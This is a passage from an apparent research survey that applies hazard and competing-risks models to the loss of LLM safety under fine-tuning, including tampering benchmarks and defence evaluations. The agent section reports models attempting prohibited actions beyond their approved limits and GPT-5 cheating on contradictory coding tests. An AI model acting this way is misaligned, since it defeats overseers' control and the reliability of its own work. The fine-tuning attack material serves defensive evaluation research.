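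More than one of these failures can happen in the same run, since a model that has stopped refusing can still become dishonest later. An analysis of first failures leaves out any later ones. To find out how often honesty fails at all, testers should continue the run after the first failure and analyse honesty separately.

### TamperBench and the limit on capability loss

TamperBench (Hossain et al., KDD 2026) includes a rule about capability loss. The benchmark tests open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering: two forms of harmless fine-tuning, six forms of harmful fine-tuning and one attack that alters internal representations without changing the weights. The main experiment covered 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences.

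For each pair of model and fine-tuning method, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings, including training lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps. They did not run this search for the representation attack, because each run needed seven to eight times the resources. They measured capability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and discarded any trial in which the score fell by more than 10% of its starting value. They then chose the remaining trial with the highest harmfulness score, a judge's rating from 0 to 1 of how useful the model's replies to harmful requests are.

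Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller searches on two larger models gave similar scores of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B.

Under the 10% rule, capability loss is a competing event, because a trial that crosses the limit cannot count as a successful attack. Suppose 20 of 40 trials end with a harmful and capable model, 12 with a harmful but incapable one, and 8 with a model that still refuses. Counting the 12 incapable models as unsuccessful attacks gives a success rate of 50%, leaving them out gives 71%, and counting them as successes gives 80%.

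TamperBench reports the worst eligible trial, not the share of trials that succeed. A model that collapsed in 39 of its 40 trials could have the same score as one that never collapsed, even though it would be much harder to attack without a long search. The benchmark also tests the model only at the end of each trial, so it could miss a long run that produced a harmful and capable model partway through and then ruined it, although the shorter trials would catch some of these cases.

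Hossain and colleagues also tried looser limits. Allowing a 20% loss raised harmfulness further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no limit, the search often selected badly damaged models. For example, one form of harmful fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged would probably give an attacker little practical help.

Fewer runs count as collapsed under a looser limit. If loosening the limit halved the hazard of collapse in the worked example from 0.003 to 0.0015, the share of runs that lose safety by step 300 without collapsing first would rise from 31% to 37%, even though the models and their training were the same. Testers should therefore report results at several limits.

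The limit is relative to each model's own starting score, so it misses damage done before the test. TAR, one of the defences, lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but that version of Llama 3 8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Two other defences left Llama models with scores of 7% to 9%, roughly the same as guessing among ten options. A model at 8% answers about 45 of the 560 questions correctly, and five fewer correct answers would put it over the limit. An absolute minimum score would avoid this problem.

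Low capability can also look like resistance to tampering. After harmful tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base, but the two refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

The benchmark results are also a reason to doubt that collapse and safety loss are independent. Across 48 model-attack pairs, changes in harmfulness and capability had a correlation of −0.39, so capability tended to fall more when harmfulness rose more. Even a moderate link would bias an estimate that treats collapse as ordinary censoring, although Hossain and colleagues call the changes largely independent. Some defences are designed to produce this link, and Zloczower and colleagues observed several defended runs in which capability fell as harmfulness rose.

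### Agents that can stop safely

No published study appears to have fitted a competing-risks model to data on language-model safety. The hazard models by Talokar et al. and Bogdanov et al. each cover only one type of event.

The closest work is a theoretical model for agents, which Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, published in October. At each attempt, an agent may complete its task, stop safely, or escape, meaning that it takes an action with an effect outside its approved limits. If none of these happens, it continues. A safe stop means that the agent declares the task impossible or hands it to a person. With constant hazards, the probability of escape within K attempts is

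F(K) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K),

where e is the hazard of escape and h is the total hazard of all endings. This is the formula used above for safety loss and collapse. If the task is impossible, the agent will eventually escape unless it sometimes stops or a monitor ends the run.

Bouke also splits the escape hazard into the chance that the agent attempts a prohibited action and the chance that the environment allows it to succeed. In one study, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in only 41%. A tester who records only completed actions could wrongly conclude that the model held back when the environment had blocked it.

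On coding tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could flag the task for a person. Flagging may have ended runs before the model cheated, or having the option may have made cheating less likely at each attempt. Bouke notes that the overall percentages fit either explanation.

Of the 102 agent evaluations Bouke reviewed, only 26 recorded safe stopping as a fully separate outcome, and 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure. None released all the data needed to fit the model, and Bouke ran the estimation software only as a check on a small local model. The review also covers 22 incidents. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A log of final outcomes would not show these attempts, so attempted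 stops need their own record.

### Behaviour that fails and later recovers

A multi-state model follows each unit beyond its first event, where a competing-risks model stops. It has a set of possible states, such as safe, failed and collapsed, and a separate hazard for each permitted move between them. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes competing risks as the simplest multi-state model, with one starting state and final states that no unit can leave. If failed models can recover, the tester adds a move from failed back to safe.

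Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, published data that suit this approach. They tested eight models on 500 scenarios in which a user describes a serious illness, intends to treat it without a doctor and asks about medication. Two fixed follow-up messages then pursue the same aim in other words. A judge labelled each reply safe, leaky (relevant information but no usable guidance) or unsafe (usable guidance). The published counts for all 4,000 conversations give these rates:

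| Turn | Unsafe replies at this turn | Hazard of a first unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 63% | 54% |
| 3 | 53% | 17% |

The share of unsafe replies fell by only 10 percentage points between turns 2 and 3, but the hazard of a first unsafe reply fell by more than two thirds. Among conversations that began safely, the hazard also fell within individual models, from 22% to 4% for Grok 4.3 and from 89% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios and follow-up messages differ in difficulty, so these drops don't show that models became more resistant with time. At turn 2, unsafe replies followed 80% of messages asking what other people take, but only 22% of those about obtaining the medicine.

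The counts also give the probability of each move from turn 2 to turn 3:

| Reply at turn 2 | Safe at turn 3 | Leaky at turn 3 | Unsafe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (1,182 conversations) | 77.5% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| Leaky (297) | 40.7% | 22.6% | 36.7% |
| Unsafe (2,521) | 19.6% | 6.2% | 74.2% |

The simplest multi-state models assume that the next move depends only on the current state, not on how the unit reached it (the Markov assumption). This assumption does not hold in these data. Of the conversations that were unsafe at turn 2, 26% returned to safe replies if they had started safely (405 of 1,565), but only 9% if they had started unsafely (85 of 936). A better model would include the earlier state as a covariate or allow for differences between scenarios.

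Judge errors are a particular problem here, because one wrong label can create both a false failure and a false recovery. In a sample of 400 conversations, physicians found 46 recoveries from an unsafe reply at turn 2. The automated judge identified 33 of them and reported seven that the physicians did not. It was much more accurate at deciding whether a conversation contained any unsafe reply.

How much recovery matters depends on how the model is used. In a conversation, the first failure matters most because a later refusal can't undo dangerous advice. In harmful fine-tuning, an attacker can keep the most useful checkpoint even if later training ruins the model. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own product needs to know how safe the version it will release is, whatever happened at earlier checkpoints.

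## How refusal and honesty fade under harmless fine-tuning

Most companies that fine-tune a model want to teach it a task, not weaken its refusals, but Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that refusals can weaken anyway. How much a company can rely on a good result at an early checkpoint depends on how the risk of failure changes as fine-tuning continues.

### The quartic law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict a specific shape for the loss of safety in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They first ask why harmless fine-tuning damages safety at all. Earlier experiments suggested that safety depends on a small part of the model, because removing a particular 3% of the weights destroys it while removing a random 3% has little effect. If a model has a billion weights, and so a billion independent directions in which it can change, and 100 of those directions matter for safety, a random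 update puts only about one ten-millionth of its squared length into them. Harmless fine-tuning should therefore do almost no damage.

Springer and colleagues define damage as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal replies to a set of safety prompts. They assume that the original model already matches the ideal replies perfectly, which makes the damage equal to the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on those prompts. For small changes,

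damage ≈ ½ × (λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + …),

where x₁ is the distance moved in the first direction and λ₁ is the curvature there, which sets how sharply damage grows with distance.

The law holds only under three conditions. A few sensitive directions must have high curvature, and the rest almost none. The first fine-tuning updates must barely move along the sensitive directions. The slope of the fine-tuning objective must then change during training so that later updates turn towards them.

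With one sensitive direction, the calculation is short. The model starts with no speed in that direction but a steady acceleration c, so after training for time t it has moved

x = ½ct².

Its damage is then

½λx² = λc²t⁴ / 8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

If the first update already points partly in the sensitive direction, with speed v, then x = vt and the damage is ½λv²t², so doubling the time multiplies the damage by only four. Springer and colleagues treat this as the simpler case, in which the new task directly changes safety behaviour. When the speed v and acceleration c have the same sign, the speed contributes more to the distance until t = 2v/c. Even a slight initial overlap therefore makes the damage grow roughly as t² at first.

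### Gaps in the proof

The law gives a lower bound on damage early in training, so the actual damage may grow faster. It also describes gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, whereas most fine-tuning uses optimizers that rescale each update.

The proof in the appendix has a gap. It subtracts an error term that grows as t³, because the model's total movement grows as t. Most of that movement is in harmless directions. When t is small, which is where the law should apply, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1), so the subtraction can cancel the whole bound.

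The region of safe models may also be curved. Suppose the damage is ½λ(x − by²)², where y is a direction that is harmless at the start. A path along x = by² accelerates into the sensitive direction and meets all three conditions, but does no damage. A second appendix addresses this problem by letting the sensitive directions rotate during training. Its correction grows as t², the same rate as the drift itself, although the main text describes such corrections as affecting only constants and smaller terms. The appendix requires the acceleration γ to exceed the rotation constant ρ, but its bound contains γ/2 − ρ, so γ would have to be more than twice ρ.

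A fourth-power law is therefore a plausible description of how damage begins when the first updates miss the sensitive directions. It is not structurally inevitable, although Springer and colleagues call it that.

### From damage to hazard

The law describes average damage to one model and doesn't cover failures. Deriving a hazard from it requires assuming how much damage the model can take before it stops refusing each prompt.

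Suppose the damage is ct⁴ for every prompt, where c is now simply a constant, and each prompt breaks for good once the damage passes that prompt's own tolerance. If the tolerances follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, then

S(t) = exp(−at⁴), with a = c/μ,

and the hazard is h(t) = 4at³. This is a Weibull model with k = 4, whose hazard grows eightfold each time t doubles. Under the same assumption, damage that grows as t² gives k = 2 and a hazard that rises in a straight line.

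The table shows what this would mean for a run with a constant learning rate in which 1% of prompts break in the first 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant hazard | Damage grows as t² | Damage grows as t⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 200 | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| 300 | 3% | 9% | 56% |
| 400 | 4% | 15% | 92% |

The hazard's shape depends on how the tolerances are distributed. If they follow a Weibull distribution with shape m, the hazard has k = 4m. It is constant at m = 0.25 and falls when m is smaller, meaning the tolerances are more widely spread. A rising or falling hazard across prompts would therefore neither confirm nor disprove the quartic law.

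The t in the law corresponds to the running sum of the learning rate, not the number of steps. During a linear warmup, that sum grows roughly as the square of the step count. A tester who counts steps would therefore see t² damage grow as the fourth power of the step count, and t⁴ damage as the eighth.

### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and scored each model's replies to 520 harmful requests before and after training. Scores from only two points in training can't show the shape of a curve, so none of the experiments measured the exponent.

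The researchers tested whether safety is concentrated in a few directions by using 100 safe replies to estimate the curvature of each part of the model. The estimated curvature dropped steeply after the first few directions. But some concentration was guaranteed if each reply supplied one gradient, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has curvature in at most 100 of the 4,096 directions the researchers kept.

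Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) provide better evidence in *SafeAnchor*, using 500 examples and a comparison with random training data. On safety examples, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the total in the average layer, while the random data gave a nearly flat spread. They measured this within LoRA, a method that trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Springer and colleagues also calculated an overlap score, which multiplies the final change in the weights by the estimated curvature. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for datasets that did more harm, but it failed to flag one set of 100 instruction examples chosen for their tendency to weaken safety. Under LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harm. The score can be used to test the formula for damage at a given distance, but not whether the distance grows as t², because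 it uses only the end of the run.

The change in harmfulness varied widely. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5, training all of Qwen's weights on 100 school mathematics problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42, and training with LoRA raised it to 3.63. On the same problems, LLaMA's score rose from 1.11 to only 1.38 when all weights were trained, and ended at 1.10 with LoRA. That LoRA run and another LLaMA run, on dialogue summaries, ended slightly below the starting score, although the paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Qwen's learning rate was twice LLaMA's, so the comparison doesn't show which model's safety training better withstands fine-tuning.

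A direct test of the exponent would use a constant learning rate, closely spaced early checkpoints and several seeds. At each checkpoint, the tester would measure the KL divergence from the original model on safety prompts, then plot it against training time on log-log axes. A slope of 4 would support the quartic law, and a slope of 2 would support the simpler case. The divergence changes before the model stops refusing any prompt, so the test doesn't depend on the prompts' tolerances.

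### A delay, then a collapse

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest published match to a rising hazard. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, for ten passes in batches of eight, or 6,250 steps. A separate model scored the safety of its replies. They also tracked how far its weights moved towards those of a version trained on harmful replies.

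In the first phase, this drift rose from 0 to 6.0, while the safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The score then fell below 1.0. Under the rule for reading published curves, this suggests a rising hazard, but this and the other hazard shapes given below are interpretations.

The late collapse in safety fits the quartic law, but the mechanism doesn't seem to. Springer and colleagues predict that movement into the sensitive directions starts slowly and speeds up, whereas Wang and colleagues saw drift that was fastest at the start and slowed as safety collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the model leaving a safe region, within which it tolerates moderate drift. The two studies define their directions differently, so Wang and colleagues' measurements don't directly test the prediction, but they do show that safety can collapse late without drift speeding up late.

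The pattern appeared in five of six combinations of model and dataset, covering Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the Alpaca instruction data, where safety declined more evenly.

Longer runs show that damage can't keep growing as the fourth power of training steps. Qwen3-8B's safety score started at about 5.0 and finished at 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples and at −0.3 after training on 50,000. At ten passes each, the runs took 3,750 and 62,500 steps. The longer run had about 17 times as many steps, but its score fell only 4.4 times as far (5.3 points compared with 1.2). Under a fourth-power law, it would have fallen about 77,000 times as far. The safety score is not the same as the damage in the law, but no reasonable conversion between them would close that gap.

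### One domain after another

Companies often adapt the same model several times. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn. Each of the three main subjects had 5,000 examples and three passes, or about 940 steps at the stated batch size of 16. Their safety score averages three percentages: refusals of harmful requests, truthful answers and freedom from social bias. The table compares ordinary LoRA with SafeAnchor, their protective method, using averages over five seeds.

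| After training on | Ordinary score | Share of score lost | SafeAnchor score | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 91.4 | – | 91.4 | – |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 14% | 89.8 | 2% |
| Law | 61.5 | 21% | 87.1 | 3% |
| Code | 43.6 | 29% | 85.2 | 2% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 25% | 83.4 | 2% |
| Science | 24.9 | 24% | 81.6 | 2% |

Without protection, the share of the current score lost with each subject doubles over the first three subjects and then levels off at about a quarter, which suggests that the hazard rises and then stays roughly constant. Guo and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to a floor, since refusals on this model rarely drop below about 20%. If the combined score also had a floor of 20, the share of the remaining distance to that floor lost at each stage would be 18%, 29%, 43%, 46% and 61%, and the apparent hazard would rise throughout. Whether the hazard levels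 off or keeps rising therefore depends on the combined score's floor, which nobody has measured.

The subjects could also differ in how much harm they do. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of the first three, and the unprotected model always finished between 40.5 and 44.9, so the order hardly affects the total. To separate the effect of a subject from the effect of its position, a tester would also need the scores in the middle of each sequence.

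### Other shapes

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tested fine-tuning on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 harmless examples. Harmfulness changed little at first, rose fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off. Treated as a survival curve, these results suggest that the hazard rises and later falls. But the gaps between sizes are widest in the middle, so a steady rise per example would also produce its largest jumps there. Frailty or recovery could also explain the levelling off.

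According to Springer and colleagues, a 2024 study by He, Xia and Henderson found that refusals dropped sharply within five steps of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on standard instruction data. Springer and colleagues count this as support for the quartic law. But unless the tester checks the model after every step, any steep curve fits a collapse that fast, including one with a falling hazard.

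Work by Ji and colleagues on "elasticity" raises the same difficulty. According to Guo and colleagues, it found that models tend to return to the behaviour of their first training phase, and that larger models do so more strongly. A quick return followed by slower change would suggest a falling hazard, but the tendency alone doesn't show that change follows this pattern. The stronger return in larger models also seems to conflict with Sabbaghi and colleagues' finding that larger models kept more of their safety at a given KL divergence. Both could be true if the same training produces a greater KL divergence in larger models.

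### Two forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a different theory, which describes probabilities instead of directions in the weights. It defines an alignment score as the probability that the model's reply is acceptable, and calculates how one small training update changes that score. The change is the sum of two forces. The driving force comes from the new data and depends on whether its text resembles the model's acceptable or unacceptable replies. The rebound force comes from the model's current behaviour and pulls a strongly aligned model back.

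At each position in the reply, the theory multiplies the sum of the forces by s(1 − s), where s is the probability that the reply will turn out acceptable. This factor is 0.001 when s is 0.999, 0.09 when s is 0.9 and 0.25 when s is 0.5. The same force therefore has little visible effect on a very safe model and a large effect on one that is already unreliable.

If the net downward force f stayed constant and all prompts were alike, s would follow

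ds/dt = −f × s × (1 − s).

Dividing the rate of loss by s gives a hazard of f × (1 − s), which starts near zero, rises as refusals fail and levels off at f. This resembles the first part of the SafeAnchor curve and would also look like a delay followed by a collapse. In the full theory, the rebound force weakens as alignment declines, so the hazard could later fall. The theory assumes that the pattern of influence between training examples and test prompts is roughly stable during fine-tuning, which is more plausible for short runs.

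In the simplest version, the strength of the rebound depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible next word in acceptable replies. This sum is 1 if every refusal opens with the same word and 0.1 if ten opening words are equally likely. Models with varied refusals should therefore lose them more slowly. Huang and colleagues report controlled experiments consistent with this prediction. They also found that a model that had lost its safety training relearned it faster than it had first learned it, so some of the training may remain after refusals disappear.

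### The wording of refusals

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of how safe replies are worded. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones, pairing the harmful requests with different kinds of safe reply. They then continued training on 10,000 ordinary examples. Each cell below gives the share of harmful replies before and after this second stage. The figure in brackets is the share of prompts that went from a safe reply to a harmful one, assuming none went the other way.

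| Safe replies used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49% → 75% (50%) | 24% → 87% (82%) | 42% → 80% (65%) |
| Replies from an existing chat model | 47% → 64% (32%) | 18% → 73% (67%) | 38% → 69% (50%) |
| Explanations fitted to each request | 29% → 59% (42%) | 11% → 70% (67%) | 35% → 61% (39%) |

Fixed refusals faded fastest in all three models. The fitted explanations, the paper's proposed method, gave the lowest final harmfulness every time, but part of that advantage was there before the second stage. The explanations faded more slowly than ordinary chat-model replies on Llama, at the same rate on Mistral, and faster on Qwen.

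Fixed refusals also held up worse than fitted explanations when the second stage used 7,473 mathematics problems, which took about 700 steps. The Llama model trained on fixed refusals went from refusing 60.6% of harmful requests to 16.2%, keeping about a quarter of its refusals. The model trained on fitted explanations went from 67.7% to 34.2%, keeping about half.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal is an isolated habit, easy to learn and easy to overwrite. In their tests, a model learned one fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. The fitted explanations are also longer and more varied than the fixed refusal, and the experiments don't separate the effects of fit, length and variety.

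A high safety score before fine-tuning didn't predict how long the safety would last. After safety training on pairs of better and worse replies, a Mistral model gave harmful replies to 0.06% of requests and a Vicuna model to 7.6%. After both were fine-tuned on the same 10,000 ordinary examples, the rates were 75% and 49%, respectively. A buyer relying on the earlier scores would have chosen the Mistral model, which lost its safety faster.

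### The choice of data

Two harmless datasets of the same size can have very different effects on safety. Wang and colleagues ranked ordinary examples by their estimated risk to safety, then trained separate models on 1,000 examples from each of five risk levels. Qwen3-8B complied with 71% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest level and 2.6% after the safest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 80% and 4.7%. Assuming proportional hazards, and that the model never goes back to refusing a prompt once it has complied, the hazard ratio for Qwen3-8B would be about 48. The ranking made with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, where compliance ranged from 29% down to 2%.

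Removing risky examples isn't always enough. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines training examples whose updates directly oppose those of safety training. Harmless fine-tuning raised a model's attack success rate from 0% to 83.0%, or to 54.2% when the strongest conflicts were avoided. The strongest conflicts therefore made the loss of safety worse but weren't necessary for it. Springer and colleagues would expect this if later updates turn towards the sensitive directions, although weaker conflicts in the remaining data could also explain it.

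Because of these differences, a half-life measured on one dataset may not hold for another. A company that measures how long refusals last when it fine-tunes a model on customer-service data can't assume they would last as long if it fine-tuned the same model on its legal documents for the same number of steps.

### Learning rate and batch size

Training settings also affect how much of its earlier abilities a model keeps. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and averaged its results on nine kinds of earlier ability, including refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks. On a task that involved using software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered performance on the new skill by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The main findings were the same for a 14-billion-parameter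 model.

Choosing fine-tuning settings only by their score on the new task can make the model lose more of its old abilities. On chemistry questions, the settings with the best new-task score beat a more balanced choice by 2.2 points on that task but lost 7.1 more points on the old abilities. Most of the loss came from tests in which the model writes its own text, a group that includes both safety tests.

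The results also bear on how to measure the amount of fine-tuning. Every run in the main experiments made two passes over the data, so halving the batch size doubled the number of steps and, at the same learning rate, the running sum. Below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, smaller batches generally learned the new task as well or better, with no extra forgetting. If the running sum alone determined the damage, the extra steps should have increased it. Under a fourth-power law, doubling the sum would multiply the damage by 16, though 16 times a very small loss could still go unnoticed. The size of each step seems to matter too, so two runs with equal sums may not be equally safe.

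Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign of severe forgetting in the training itself, since the total distance the weights moved was similar in runs with and without it. Wang and colleagues measured movement in a particular direction and found that it grew as safety declined. For an early warning, a company will probably have to test refusals at checkpoints instead of relying on the overall size of the change. Joshi and colleagues also found that three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine tests.

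Stopping fine-tuning sooner does not reliably prevent forgetting. In one of their runs, a model that had learned chemistry lost much of that skill early in its next round of training, and they concluded that fewer passes over the data would not have prevented the loss. The run did not track refusals, so it doesn't show whether they also fade early.

### Protecting the sensitive directions

SafeAnchor applies the geometric theory. It estimates which directions matter for safety, removes most of each update's movement along them, and recalculates the directions after every subject. It also penalizes changes in the model's output on safety examples and retrains the model briefly if refusals drop too far. After three subjects, the protected model scored 85.2 on safety, compared with 43.6 for ordinary training, while its average on the new subjects was only 1.3 points lower than with ordinary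 training.

Springer and colleagues argue that protecting a fixed set of directions works only temporarily, because curvature bends training back into them. Guo and colleagues tested a version that never recalculated the directions. It scored 80.1. Updating the directions improved the score by 5.1 points, but most of the benefit remained without updates. That version kept the other safeguards, which probably helped. Even so, over nearly 3,000 steps it didn't show the rapid collapse that a fourth-power law might suggest.

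### Honesty after further training

There is much less evidence on honesty. Guo et al. and Joshi et al. both used TruthfulQA, which measures accuracy more than honesty. It consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

The two studies also suggest different effects on truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores stayed comparatively stable, even in runs where abilities that require written text fell sharply. In SafeAnchor's unprotected runs, the combined score fell by 47.8 points after three subjects. Refusals make up a third of that score, so losing all of them could account for at most 33.3 points. The other two parts, truthfulness and freedom from bias, must together have lost at least 43 percentage points. General knowledge fell only from 46.1% to 44.8% over the same training, so forgotten facts are an unlikely explanation.

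Joshi and colleagues had the model choose among fixed answers, which may hide a change that appears when it writes its own answers. A model could also become careless about misconceptions without becoming willing to deceive. Publishing the three parts of the SafeAnchor score separately for each subject would show when truthfulness began to fall.

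## How refusal fades under harmful fine-tuning

An attacker who has a model's weights can keep fine-tuning it on harmful examples until it stops refusing. The developer of an open-weight model has to build in any protection before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how much to train. If a defence only delays failure, a test that stops too early will overstate how long safety lasts.

### Delay or lasting protection

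Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and sorted them into two strategies. Anchoring defences are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it but are designed to ruin its general capability in the process, so the attacker gets a useless model.

All fifteen defenses assume a limited attacker. Some train the model to keep refusing when its weights or internal activations change by up to a set amount. Others scramble the activations that harmful requests produce, simulate a short attack and train the model to withstand it, or make the model lose capability as it learns from harmful data. A real attacker can exceed those limits, and once training has moved the weights far enough from the released model, fine-tuning on harmful data may work as well as it would on an undefended model.

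This argument predicts a hazard that stays near zero and then jumps, or climbs gradually if some runs leave the protected region sooner than others. A defence could instead slow the loss of safety throughout. Suppose that an undefended model has a 0.5% risk of failing at each training step. One defence prevents all failures for 200 steps and then stops working, while another permanently halves the risk. The table shows the share of training runs that would have failed:

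| Step | Undefended | 200-step delay | Halved hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 63% | 0% | 39% |
| 400 | 87% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 92% |

At step 400 the two defences look equally good, although one no longer has any effect. By step 1,000 neither looks much better than no defence. Evaluators need checkpoints from the first few hundred steps to tell them apart.

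### Seventy-two defended runs

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences. Four use anchoring (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning and Booster) and two use self-destruction (CTRAP and SDD). None of the six scrambles activations, so the results don't cover that approach.

The researchers applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They then fine-tuned every defended model on the same harmful data for 3,375 steps at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. This gave 72 defended runs, which they compared with 12 runs on undefended models.

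All 72 defended runs ended with a higher harmfulness score than at release. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The defences made almost no difference in this setting by step 3,375, though they may have helped earlier, which the final scores do not measure.

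They also show why a failure threshold needs an undefended model for comparison. With a threshold of 0.6, a tester would have classed all seven models as safe at the final checkpoint, including the undefended one.

Four runs at the highest learning rate show how much the outcomes varied. Capability is the average score on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
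|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine on Llama-2 is the clearest failure, because the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is designed to make capability collapse, but Zephyr's capability fell by only 13%. That drop would still exceed a 10% limit like TamperBench's, so a tester using such a limit would record it as a competing event.

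Qwen3 with VAA ended with a capability score close to chance, so the late fall in its harmfulness probably reflects damage to the model rather than a return of refusals.

VAA on Zephyr is the main exception. Harmfulness stayed low at every checkpoint and at all three learning rates. But the defence had already lowered Zephyr's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. Zloczower and colleagues don't claim that the defence would withstand a longer attack.

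### Do the curves show a delay?

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defences delay the return of harmful behaviour without preventing it. Their results strongly support the claim that most defences don't prevent it, but are weaker evidence for a general delay, because harmfulness in most defended runs rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended models.

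A short delay would be hard to see in this design. Fifteen of the 21 checkpoints fall within the learning rate warmup. If the rate then decays to zero by the end of the run, those fifteen cover only the first tenth of the running sum of the learning rate. Three checkpoints, at steps 488, 718 and 1,057, lie between the end of the warmup and the end of the first epoch. The published curves also use a logarithmic horizontal axis, which can make a delay appear where there is none.

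A curve that levels off in the third epoch may show only that training had nearly stopped, because under the same assumption the first epoch contains 54% of the running sum and the third only 7%. Zloczower and colleagues cite a 2019 recommendation by Carlini and colleagues to double the number of attack iterations and check that success doesn't increase. From step 1,557 to step 3,375 the number of steps more than doubles, but the running sum grows by only 36%, so a flat curve over that stretch wouldn't pass this check.

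The existing data allow one further check. A run at the lowest learning rate reaches about the same running sum after its full 3,375 steps as a run at the highest rate reaches by step 338. If the running sum determines how much safety is lost, harmfulness at the end of the slow run should roughly match harmfulness at the fast run's step-331 checkpoint. A large difference would mean that the sum is a poor measure of how far these attacks have progressed.

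### What one seed can't show

The 72 runs come from 24 defended models, each attacked once at each of three learning rates. Every attack used the same random seed, and the training software kept the examples in the same order in every epoch.

One run per condition is too few to estimate how much the failure time varies between runs, calculate a confidence interval for it or measure a hazard across runs. Harmfulness rose in all 24 models, so the general trend is not in doubt, but individual exceptions are much less certain. If one seed in three would break VAA on Zephyr, a test with one seed would miss the weakness 67% of the time, and a test with five independent seeds would miss it 13% of the time.

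Chance results have already misled researchers about other defences. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the original tests of two such defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

RepNoise scrambles the activations that harmful requests produce. Its developers reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack with five seeds, they could reproduce the original results. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

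### How TAR's claim changed

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known defence that trains a model against simulated attacks. TAR's main version is meant to keep a model from recovering hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The developers test for this knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%.

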